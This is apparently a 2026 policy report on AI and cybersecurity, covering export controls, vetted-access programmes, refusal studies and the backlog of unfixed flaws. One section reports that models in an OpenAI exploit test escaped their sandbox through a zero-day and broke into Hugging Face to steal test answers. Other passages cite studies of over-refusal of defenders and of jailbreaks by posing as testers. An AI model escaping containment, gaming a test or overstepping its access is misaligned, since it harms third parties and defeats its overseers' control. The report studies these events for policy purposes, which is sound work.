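Edgard Capdevielle, chief executive of the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that "while defenders are bound by policy, attackers are not". Yet criminals with Fable accounts lost access at the same time as hospitals did. Capdevielle also thought it necessary to assume that adversaries had frontier models or slightly older ones that were almost as powerful, but defenders had the slightly older models too.

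However, the shutdown probably hindered attackers very little, because the hacking cases that Anthropic reported up to August all involved its other models, which the order did not cover.

In the earlier worked example's terms, withdrawing Fable delayed everyone alike. Withdrawing Mythos 5 from vetted partners was worse for defenders, because they lost 14 days or more of the time in which they had the model and attackers did not. Going by the open-weight lag in computer security, that head start might have been four to seven months, so the loss was real but smaller than talk of disarmament suggests.

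No published figures show whether the shutdown increased attacks or made software makers slower to repair flaws. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) says that the loss "stunted" the cyber capabilities of allies. That is plausible for foreign organisations using Mythos, but most of them had probably joined the programme only on 2 June, ten days before the order.

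Counting attacks before, during and after the shutdown would not settle the question. All Fable users lost access on the same day, so there is no group that kept it to compare them with. Other things also changed in those weeks. Anthropic had just admitted about 150 more organisations to Project Glasswing, and on 13 June Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a new open-weight model available to both attackers and defenders. Nineteen days is also short compared with the life of a software flaw. If a maintainer missed one in June because Mythos was off, an attacker might not exploit it until the autumn.

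A better test would compare the partners that regained Mythos 5 on 26 June with those that had to wait longer. Officials chose which partners went first, so the two groups would differ in other ways, but a researcher could check whether their disclosures had followed similar trends before June. Even then, the comparison would be weak evidence about the effects of a longer or wider restriction. Defenders who lost Fable still had Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. An order covering every frontier model would have left them with open-weight models, which were months behind on security.

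### The staged release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day the first Mythos users got their access back, OpenAI said it would initially offer three new GPT-5.6 models only to selected partners. Sobhan reports that the government had asked for this. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government new frontier models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. OpenAI said it did not want government reviews of access to become the long-term default, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the process was not "quite" optimal.

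The company launched GPT-5.6 generally in July, according to the Financial Times report quoted by Willison, so the public waited five weeks at most. The staged release was much less disruptive than the order against Anthropic because nobody lost a tool they were already using. It also gave the selected partners a head start. In the worked example, attackers take one month to adopt a model and defenders take three. At those speeds, a one-month wait for the public would have cut the attackers' lead over the partners from two months to one, but defenders who weren't selected would have gained nothing relative to attackers.

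Such arrangements may not be fully voluntary. After the Anthropic order, an administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the government before release. Another person described the result as "a de-facto licensing regime". Companies also have a strong reason to agree to government requests after seeing a competitor lose its best product in an evening.

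### How allies reacted

The order made no exception for America's allies. The MP Al Carns, quoted in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), said British hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls another country's infrastructure can unplug it. Some European lawmakers spoke of an American "kill switch". Woodward and Rogoyski say that businesses and governments abroad had no contractual remedy for their loss.

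Foreign users of Mythos also waited longer. Only American organisations got it back on 26 June, and on 30 June Anthropic was still arranging access for its international partners.

Rival developers saw an opportunity in the order. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) notes that Z.ai promoted GLM-5.2 as a model without borders, and that Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana advertised frontier capability "without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser call all three releases responses to the order. Z.ai can hardly have built GLM-5.2 in a day, so the order probably affected the model's marketing more than its design.

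James Lewis, writing for CEPA, argues that the controls denied China very little, since it already had programmes with similar effects, and that they pushed European and Asian customers towards less erratic suppliers. It is unclear how many customers moved. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models made up about 61% of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many models. That share was below 2% in late 2024, but they don't separate the growth before the order from any growth after it.

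In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Froman describes foreign organisations as now choosing between American models that they might lose at any time and domestic and open-weight models that are a step behind. They can use both. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models as a hedge. For example, a bank in Seoul could use the best closed model each day and keep a tested open-weight one ready on its own machines, provided that its government did not forbid it to use Chinese models.

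## Do AI safeguards lock out defenders, and does vetted access solve that?

Safeguards sometimes lock out defenders. In July 2026 they stopped Hugging Face from using commercial frontier models to investigate a break-in, and in a study of student security teams, older models refused about one request in eight. Developers have responded with vetted access, and since October even individual researchers have been able to apply for a Mythos model with looser safeguards. But vetted access is of little use to defenders who apply only after an attack has begun, and it gives a few companies and the US government a lot of power over who counts as a defender.

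### The break-in at Hugging Face

The intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on Hugging Face's servers, stole credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). AI software that screens the company's security alerts helped spot the intrusion. The responders then wanted to use AI to help them work out what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions.

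The responders first tried frontier models through commercial services. To have the attack analysed, they had to submit large numbers of real attack commands and pieces of exploit code. The providers' safeguards blocked these requests because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The responders then switched to GLM-5.2 on their own machines. With its help they reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys. The lockout delayed the investigation, but this analysis still took hours, when such work usually takes days.

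Hugging Face said that no usage policy had held back the attacker, while safeguards had blocked the company's own forensic work. It called this "the asymmetry problem" but added that it was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it, both to avoid being locked out and to avoid sending stolen credentials to an outside provider.

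Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident, gave the same advice in an article for SANS, a security training organisation: "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." The intrusion lasted about four days, so a company that requests an exception on the second day may get it too late.

### The attacker was a model under test

Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruders were its own models. The company had been running ExploitGym, a test of how well models turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits. To measure their full capability, it had reduced the models' refusals and run them without the filters that screen customers' requests. The models had no direct internet access, but they found a zero-day in the software that supplied them with program packages and used it to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might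 hold the answers to the test and broke in to get them.

OpenAI, a law-abiding company, had switched off its own safeguards, and no criminal or hostile state took part. Hugging Face had supposed that the attacker was using either a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight one. OpenAI would presumably have obeyed a rule about containing such tests, and it tightened its own controls afterwards even though this slowed its research. The case is therefore weak evidence that attackers ignore restrictions, and better evidence that developers need limits on what they do in their own laboratories.

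It is still good evidence that safeguards can hinder defenders. The filters would have blocked the same log if a criminal gang had produced it, and the next attacker might be a gang.

Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, found it infuriating that Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's models to respond to an attack by one of them. Hugging Face did not name the providers that blocked it, but Willison guesses they were OpenAI and Anthropic. By 28 July OpenAI had admitted Hugging Face to its vetted access scheme, which had existed since February. If Hugging Face had joined before the attack, it might have been able to analyse the log with OpenAI's models, because the scheme relaxes safeguards for work such as malware analysis. But it would have had to send attack data and credentials to an outside company, which it avoided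 by running GLM-5.2 itself.

### How often models refuse defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI models refused 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The three models, all from 2024, refused 12.2% of the requests. Every request came from a defender in an authorised contest, so any refusal was arguably a mistake.

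| Requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
| To Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| To GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| To Llama 3.3, an open-weight model | 6.6% |
| Containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without such words | 11.2% |
| Mentioning authorisation or a defensive role | 21.8% |
| Not mentioning either | 11.6% |
| About making a system harder to attack | 43.8% |
| About analysing malware | 34.3% |
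| About analysing logs | 0% |

Models refused students more often when they explained that they were defenders. When Campbell and colleagues removed the explanation from these requests and left the task unchanged, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. They suggest that the models had learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks. That association would be reasonable, because the operators behind the 2025 espionage campaign got past Claude's safeguards by posing as security testers.

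The models were reacting to more than forbidden words. Campbell and colleagues trained programs to predict which requests a model would refuse, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A program that used only suspicious words and claims of authorisation scored 0.572, while one that used a numerical representation of the whole request's meaning scored 0.827. Defenders therefore can't reliably avoid refusals by choosing different words, because what they need to discuss resembles an attack.

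The refusal rates are probably overstated, at least for some tasks. A program counted refusals by searching each response for certain phrases, and in a sample of 200 responses it flagged 50% as refusals, while human readers found 35%. One of the phrases was "potentially malicious", which a helpful answer about malware might well contain. Some of the students' requests would also have worried a careful human. One student asked for a program to try default passwords on every web application on a network. Llama refused, then gave full instructions when the researchers reworded the request.

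Many attackers use closed models, as Anthropic's and Google's reports show, and have to spend time getting around the same safeguards that defenders face. Campbell and colleagues therefore overstate the difference when they argue that refusals burden only defenders, on the grounds that attackers can use jailbreaks or models without safety training. But a defender in the middle of an attack may have less time to get around a refusal than an attacker does.

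Better refusal decisions might avoid some of this. Campbell and colleagues want models to infer a user's intent from a longer stretch of conversation. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes ignoring stated intent and judging the technical content of the request. A model would weigh an answer's value to defenders against how much it would help an attack and how much harm could follow. It would also consider the task's difficulty and how often legitimate users ask for it. An attacker can lie about his purpose more easily than he can change what he needs to know. Under this framework, a model would probably agree to explain 17,000 actions from a finished attack, because the answer would help an incident responder far more than an attacker.

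### Newer models and stricter filters

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives figures for more recent models, but on much more dangerous requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits. In OpenAI's internal test, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these tasks with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with the filters around the model removed, so nearly all the refusals came from the model's own training. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%.

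These numbers don't mean that GPT-5.6 Sol refuses almost everything a defender asks. One of OpenAI's sample requests is for a tool that bypasses a Mac's password prompts and decrypts a browser's cookies. A professional tester might have a use for such a tool, but so would a thief, and a hospital's security team could go years without needing one. The evidence on refusals in everyday work is mostly testimony. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported, without giving figures, that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across frontier models.

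Moussouris made the same complaint about Fable 5 when it returned in July. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argued that the export controls had ended but defenders now faced a new obstacle, the filter Anthropic added to get Fable back. She pointed out that defenders' daily work is coding and debugging, where the filter raises most of its false alarms. She also thought every American developer was now under pressure to adopt oversensitive filters to avoid being the next target of export controls.

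Moussouris wants to remove only the safeguards most likely to obstruct defenders. Her post doesn't measure how much the filter slows them. When the filter flags a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. This switch made no detectable difference to the ordinary programming Hua studied, but it may matter more in difficult security work. The filter can also flag requests from people who are only writing about security. Willison complained that Fable passed his article on the Hugging Face break-in to a less capable model instead of proofreading it.

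### Four ways to favour defenders

A model has no good way to check a user's story, but its developer can check the user's identity, and vetted access relies on that check. It is part of a broader strategy called differential access, which holds that the more dangerous a capability is, the fewer people should have it, but that some defenders always should. A developer would encourage everyone to use a model that writes safer code, and give almost nobody access to one that could match an intelligence service.

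Choosing the defenders takes two judgements. One is whether an organisation can use the model well and keep it safe from thieves. The other is how many people depend on that organisation. A company that makes a phone operating system scores highly on both, because it has skilled staff and can send a fix to everyone who owns the phone. A rural water utility matters a great deal to its customers, but may have nobody who could use the model. Here are four ways a developer might proceed:

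| Scheme | Main benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Give early or cheaper access to companies that build security products for essential services | Utilities without AI experts get finished tools | Building the tools and persuading utilities to adopt them takes a long time |
| Authorise independent researchers, perhaps tens of thousands, to do work that the model refuses for others | Many more people look for flaws, especially in open-source software | The developer has to check and monitor a large number of people |
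| Admit a small group of companies whose software nearly everyone uses | They can fix flaws before attackers find them | Other defenders have to wait, and thieves know whom to target |
| Keep the model in-house and test other organisations' defences as a service | The model is less likely to reach attackers | Few outsiders can find new defensive uses for it |

By September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had tried something close to all four. Anthropic's Project Glasswing began as a small group of important companies, while OpenAI's scheme was closer to the one for independent researchers.

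### Project Glasswing, Fable and Mythos

Anthropic launched the programme on 7 April with partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026). It also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Members could use Mythos Preview to search their own and open-source code for flaws, examine finished programs without their source code and attempt authorised break-ins. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. CyberScoop reported that the roughly 150 organisations that joined in June came from 15 countries.

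In that announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards robust enough to release such a model generally. The difficulty was making them both strong and precise. The safeguards on Fable 5, released a week later, were strong but not very precise, and they blocked dual-use security work in general, which Anthropic reserved for approved users of Mythos 5. Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, said the company was being deliberately conservative and that Fable might block some legitimate work, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

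The split let the public use a frontier model for non-security work without waiting for better safeguards. But defenders outside the programme often got the old model for security work.

Anthropic found a partial way around this in August. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that most of the danger comes from letting people instruct the model directly. Business customers can now use a product called Claude Security to have Mythos 5 scan code they own. They receive a list of vulnerabilities with suggested fixes, but they cannot tell Mythos to write an exploit. This suits a company that wants to check its own software, but it would not have helped Hugging Face's responders, who needed to ask a model their own questions about a log of attacks. Anthropic said it was working with security companies on other products, including ones for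 incident response.

### Who gets in now, and how

OpenAI reorganised its rules in August, and Anthropic did the same in October. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers, all of which include the newest Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers.

| Tier | Intended work | Who can apply | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit on users; Anthropic aims to decide in two days |
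| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 users; a two-week target that Anthropic is missing because of demand |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Attack tests on systems such as power grids and flight software | Organisations | Up to 25 users; Anthropic reviews applicants with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Incident response, malware analysis, finding vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | GPT-5.6 Sol without the outer filters; the model can still refuse |
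| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Vulnerability research, exploit testing | Organisations and individuals | Models trained for security, including GPT-5.6-Cyber |

An individual who applies to Anthropic for vetted access shows a government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and describes the work. An organisation also gives its registration details and attests that it has certain protections, such as two-step login. Red Team Access requires stronger evidence. A company's own testing team needs proof of a serious security programme, such as at least a year of paying outsiders who report bugs. It also needs certified testers, published work or a sample report. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check in a public register, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

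OpenAI also verifies identities and monitors use, and since September it has required individual members to log in with a physical security key. It initially offered access more widely than Anthropic did. In April, while Mythos Preview was open to about 50 organisations, OpenAI was expanding its scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. Neither company's rules give the number of applicants it rejects, which would be a better measure of how many defenders are still locked out than the number it admits.

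Approved users can still be refused. Anthropic tells members of its security programme to expect some blocks on permitted work while it refines its filters, and some activities stay off limits to everyone. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, which announced its scheme in February, ruled out creating malware or testing systems without permission. Anthropic's biological safeguards also still apply to members of its security programme, so a public health laboratory has to apply to a separate programme for life scientists, which Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* mentions.

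### Small teams

In her July post, Moussouris predicted that most organisations would never qualify for Mythos. Her prediction was reasonable when Anthropic had admitted only about 200, but the October rules have made it much less likely to come true. A volunteer who maintains an open-source program can now apply with a passport and a paid account.

Small security firms face a higher barrier. A firm without a recognised accreditation or published discovery needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and a recent report or client reference to get Red Team Access. Testers who apply as individuals can't get it. Anthropic could defend this, since exploit development is what attackers want most, but some excellent bug hunters work alone.

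Many schools and clinics have no security staff to use a model, so they depend on what their suppliers are allowed to do with it. OpenAI's rules in June barred members from using their access on behalf of customers, according to an OpenAI help page. In August it began to let companies such as CrowdStrike, Cisco and IBM build its models into their products and services. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service or product, and does not yet accept products that let customers instruct the model. A clinic that buys from a large supplier will therefore probably benefit sooner than one that relies on a local firm.

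Permission alone would not do much for organisations like these. In September, OpenAI announced *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, which commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for essential services. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. If this support reaches organisations with few experts, it may help them more than looser safeguards would.

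Vetted access is least useful to people who discover they need it during an attack. Even if Anthropic met its two-day target, a company in Hugging Face's position would spend half of a four-day intrusion waiting. An organisation's administrator may then have to switch on access for the right staff. A company can avoid the wait by applying before an attack.

### Defenders abroad

Neither company limits its programme to Americans, but a foreign defender's access depends more on politics. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists an organisation's legal environment, including the risk that somebody could compel it to hand over its access, as one reason for turning it down. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve armies, intelligence services or police forces.

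These are sensible precautions against leaks, but they could deny a hospital access because of its government's laws, however careful its staff are. A criminal who attacks that hospital may live in another country.

Some foreign defenders get access through a special arrangement. In September, OpenAI offered Daybreak to the Ukrainian government to protect civilian infrastructure. Ukraine's national response team had handled nearly 6,000 incidents in 2025. A country with weaker ties to US AI companies or the US government might have to wait longer. The June cut-off showed that a foreign organisation can pass every check and still lose its access suddenly.

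### Stolen accounts and approved users

Vetted access would do little good if attackers could steal it. They have often stolen ordinary accounts, although one criminal who tried to access an unreleased Claude model failed. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

A developer can limit the damage from a stolen API key by requiring frequent replacement, and Anthropic makes organisations in the programme replace their keys at least every seven days. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for about three weeks, which this rule would have cut to a week at most. From 15 December, Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys. Anthropic also keeps members' data by default to look for misuse, and human reviewers check what its automatic systems flag. This is awkward for members with confidential files,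 and Anthropic exempts some of them.

The checks are better at stopping impostors than patient enemies. The 2025 espionage group would now have to prove that it worked for a security company. But an intelligence service could set up a genuine testing firm, hire certified staff and wait a year. Monitoring might catch such a firm after it was admitted, if its requests looked different from other testers'.

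Vetting users does not stop a model from misbehaving on its own. The models that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, which had good reason to use them safely. Like the models in these programmes, they refused fewer requests than usual. OpenAI acknowledges that Daybreak models carry extra risk from "misuse or misalignment", where misalignment means that the model may pursue its task in ways nobody intended. It advises members to run the models away from important systems and the open internet, and to have software review risky actions before the model takes them. OpenAI had isolated its own test from the internet, but the models still got out. A bank with a smaller security team might do no better, so admitting more defenders also creates more places where such an accident could happen.

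### Who decides who is a defender

Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos before there was a public application process, according to Axios. Some of the first members, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, so early access also gave them an advantage over competitors. Published criteria are fairer than private lobbying, but Anthropic still decides which security firms may build on Mythos, and it sells a security product of its own.

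*We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, from the Stimson Center think tank (2026), objects more broadly that restricting access concentrates control over AI in a few companies and US agencies, and that a government could use safety rules to punish companies it dislikes. It favors spending on stronger systems and faster patching instead. It concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, the first model of its kind, but warns about the precedent.

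The alternatives to letting the developer choose who gets access are not obviously better. If nobody chose, Anthropic would have to give Mythos to everyone, including criminals, or to no one. If governments chose, access would depend even more on diplomacy. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body with members from companies and governments might eventually take over large security projects like this one. For now, Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a member's access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but the rules contain no mention of an outside body that would hear a defender's appeal.

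## Does AI in defenders' hands make people safer?

AI in defenders' hands makes people safer when people fix the flaws it finds and install those fixes on the machines that need them. Some large software companies now do this on a scale nobody managed before 2026. Elsewhere, AI finds flaws much faster than people can deal with them, and many organisations are slow to install the fixes they already have.

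Protecting users from a software flaw takes five steps. Someone has to find the flaw, confirm that it is real, write a fix and release it, and then users have to install it. The claim that restrictions disarm defenders is usually about finding flaws, because frontier models are so good at it. But if many flaws are already waiting at a later step, finding more adds little protection.

### Finding flaws

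At the beginning of 2025, language models could find fewer than 20% of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, an academic test. In 2026 they found more than 85%, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

Google's Big Sleep, an AI system that searches for vulnerabilities, has given the clearest examples of AI protecting people outside a test. Murphy and Stone describe how Google used it in 2024 to find a flaw that human reviewers had missed in SQLite, a widely used database engine. The flaw was fixed before the faulty version was released. In July 2025 Google announced that its analysts had seen signs that attackers were preparing to exploit an unknown flaw in SQLite, and that Big Sleep had found it in time for a fix. This is a single case of AI helping defenders act before a real threat, and it was reported by the company that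 built the tool.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing has produced far larger numbers. Its members found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic got that figure from a survey that only some members answered, so the true number is probably higher. But the figure counts flaws found, and attackers can still exploit any that haven't been fixed.

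### Confirming them

What a model finds is at first only a suspicion. Someone has to reproduce the problem, check that an attacker could reach the faulty code, and make sure that nobody has reported it already. Anthropic has hired six outside security firms to do this for the open-source software it scans. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
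| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

The firms had reviewed about 17% of the candidates. They confirmed 94% of those, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the 94% includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers do not intend to fix. Anthropic calls human review the "rate limiting step", and it has not had the capacity to report some confirmed flaws.

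To get round this, Anthropic now sends some reports straight to maintainers without an outside check, often because the maintainers asked for everything. Of the 5,087 reports in the table, 3,225 went out this way. The maintainers, who are often volunteers, then have to do the checking.

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Of the 34 that curl had published by early November, the project rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and had yet to assess the other nine.

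Maintainers can't rely on Claude's severity ratings to decide which reports to read first. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared ratings for flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them critical or high, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way.

Checking findings carefully before reporting them seems to help a lot. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) describes his own small AI scanning project, which cross-checks every finding and sends the maintainer reproducible evidence. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 open-source projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. That is a tiny sample from someone promoting his own work, and the checking limits how many flaws he can report.

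The most convincing evidence that a flaw is real is often a proof of concept, which is close to an exploit and so is likely to trigger a model's safeguards. Safeguards may therefore do more harm when defenders try to prove flaws than when they look for them. A defender with an ordinary account might get a list of suspected flaws from a model but no help in proving which are real, and would then add to the number of unproven reports.

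### Writing and releasing fixes

AI can also write fixes. DARPA, the American defence research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge to see whether software could find and repair flaws without human help. In the final in August 2025, the teams' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source programs and fixed 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied fixes for 11. Each task cost about $150 on average, far less than an expert would charge for days of work. The contest did not test whether maintainers would accept the fixes or whether users would install them.

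AI-written fixes need checking too. The Hacker News cites work by the security companies 1Password and Veracode showing that such fixes can introduce new vulnerabilities.

Murphy and Stone doubt that writing fixes was the main obstacle. Google's Project Zero, a team of expert bug hunters, says that software makers met its deadline, normally 90 days, for 96.9% of the flaws it reported. But Project Zero's reports are carefully checked, and many go to large companies. Maintainers have so far fixed only about 12% of the flaws in Anthropic's much larger set (629 of 5,087).

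Critics put the share even lower. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), also by Patrick Garrity, counts 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Poireault adds that another 4,866 had been sent to maintainers but not marked as fixed. Garrity found 15 new fixes in the ledger since early September and thought the results looked like "a staggering failure".

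The ledger makes progress look slower than it is. Cornelißen points out that Anthropic's total of 629 includes every flaw for which a maintainer has released a fix, while the ledger marks only 217 of these as fixed. Anthropic's total was 421 when Garrity looked in September, so maintainers had fixed about 208 more by November. More than half of the reports waiting in the ledger had probably been with maintainers for less than two months, since the number waiting rose from 2,096 to 4,866 over that period.

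Even on the more generous count, 4,458 of these flaws (5,087 − 629) were outstanding, and maintainers were fixing roughly 100 a month. At that rate they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing else. Some of the flaws will turn out not to need a fix, as happened at curl, but Anthropic also had more than 31,000 candidates that no outside firm had reviewed.

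Companies that own their software do much better. They can put their own staff on a problem and don't have to convince anyone outside the company that it is real. After Palo Alto Networks joined Glasswing, one of its releases contained over five times as many fixes as usual, according to Anthropic. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). The security journalist Brian Krebs reported that Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and that it credited language models for the volume.

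Anthropic's ledger covers only open-source software, so it includes none of these companies' fixes. Judging Glasswing by the ledger therefore leaves out the members most able to use the project. But companies choose which successes to announce, and 1,400 minor fixes might protect people less than one major fix.

### Getting fixes installed

A fix protects only those who install it. Murphy and Stone call organisations that struggle to install fixes "trailing-edge". These organisations depend on old software, have few security staff and put off updates. In the British government survey they cite, 40% of businesses used two-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in, and only 19% had given staff any security training in the previous year.

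Their main example is Equifax, the American credit-reporting company. On 6 March 2017, the makers of Apache Struts, which Equifax used to build web applications, announced a serious flaw and a fix. Equifax's staff began installing the fix at once and finished within days, except on one old application they had overlooked. Attackers got in through that application on 13 May, and the company didn't notice until 30 July. The attackers took records on about 148 million Americans.

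Equifax needed to know which of its machines ran the faulty software, not how to find the flaw or write the fix. Murphy and Stone think that an AI system which automatically kept a list of the company's software would probably have revealed the forgotten application. But auditors had told Equifax years earlier to improve its records and automate its updates, and it had not done so. A company that ignores such advice might not make good use of an AI model either.

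Some organisations can't install a fix until a supplier passes it on. In 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in software that encrypts internet traffic. Browser and web-server makers fixed their products quickly. But industrial control systems and other equipment contained the same code, and their owners had to wait weeks for the manufacturer to test an update, or never got one if the manufacturer had gone out of business.

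A fix can even make organisations that are slow to install it less safe, because attackers study it to learn what was wrong. AI has made this cheap, as GLM-5.3's $1,000 Firefox exploits showed. A fix can also lead attackers to similar flaws in nearby code. In 2025 Microsoft repaired a flaw in its file-sharing software SharePoint, and within days Chinese state hackers were exploiting a similar one that Microsoft had not yet repaired.

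When defenders use AI to release more fixes, they protect people who update promptly but also give attackers more clues for attacking everyone else. Defenders also have less and less time to act. From January 2027, Anthropic plans to give maintainers of open-source software 30 days before it publishes the details of serious flaws. The credit-rating agency Moody's found in October that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch.

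Murphy and Stone worry more about the number of attacks. Skilled attackers have been scarce, so many badly protected companies escaped attack only because they weren't worth the effort. If AI makes each attack take much less effort, those companies become worth attacking.

Such companies still benefit from other people's AI when their suppliers update software automatically. Murphy and Stone also expect AI to reduce the number of flaws in new code and eventually to give defenders a decisive advantage in spotting intruders. The danger comes before then, while organisations still run old software and attackers already have the new tools.

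### Are there fewer attacks?

Counting fixes doesn't show whether attackers succeed less often. Garrity tried to get more direct evidence by checking whether attackers had exploited the flaws Anthropic found. Of the 442 published vulnerabilities he traced to the company, attackers had exploited two, or about 0.45%.

Attackers exploit a higher share of vulnerabilities across all software. According to the French technology site Clubic, organisations had recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, and attackers exploited about 1.4% of them. At that rate, attackers would have exploited about six of Anthropic's 442.

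Garrity takes the low figure as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It could equally be a sign of success, if maintainers fixed the flaws before attackers knew about them. The two shares also aren't quite comparable, because the general one includes flaws that were discovered only because attackers were already using them, and attackers have had only a few months to use most of Anthropic's.

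The overall trend is less encouraging. The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4% while the total has doubled, so attackers must be exploiting about twice as many as before. The number of victims may not have doubled, because one flaw in a popular product can harm more people than hundreds in obscure ones. A better test would compare break-ins over time at organisations that install fixes quickly and at similar ones that don't. If AI is helping defenders, the first group should have increasingly fewer break-ins than the second.

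### A contest between attacking and defending AI

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tested whether AI is naturally better at attack or defence. They ran 23 matches on Hack The Box, a platform where people practise hacking. In each 15-minute match, two teams received identical servers with security flaws. Each team used one copy of Claude Sonnet 4 to defend its own server and another to attack its opponent's. This gave 46 attempts at each role.

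| Outcome | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Attacker broke in | 13 of 46 (28.3%) |
| Defender fixed at least one flaw | 25 of 46 (54.3%) |
| Defender also kept every service running | 11 of 46 (23.9%) |
| Defender also kept the intruder out | 7 of 46 (15.2%) |

In tests by Balassone and colleagues, defenders initially seemed to do much better than attackers, because fixing one flaw was easier than breaking in. But defenders often broke something in the process, for example by changing remote-login settings that had nothing wrong with them. When they were also required to keep the server working, neither side had a statistically significant advantage. The researchers concluded that attackers do not inevitably have an advantage.

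The experiment was too small to show that the sides were equal. On the strictest measure, attackers succeeded 13 percentage points more often than defenders. The 95% interval for that difference runs from 4 points in the defenders' favour to 30 points in the attackers', so a large advantage for attackers is still possible. Some of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the software that ran the AI agents.

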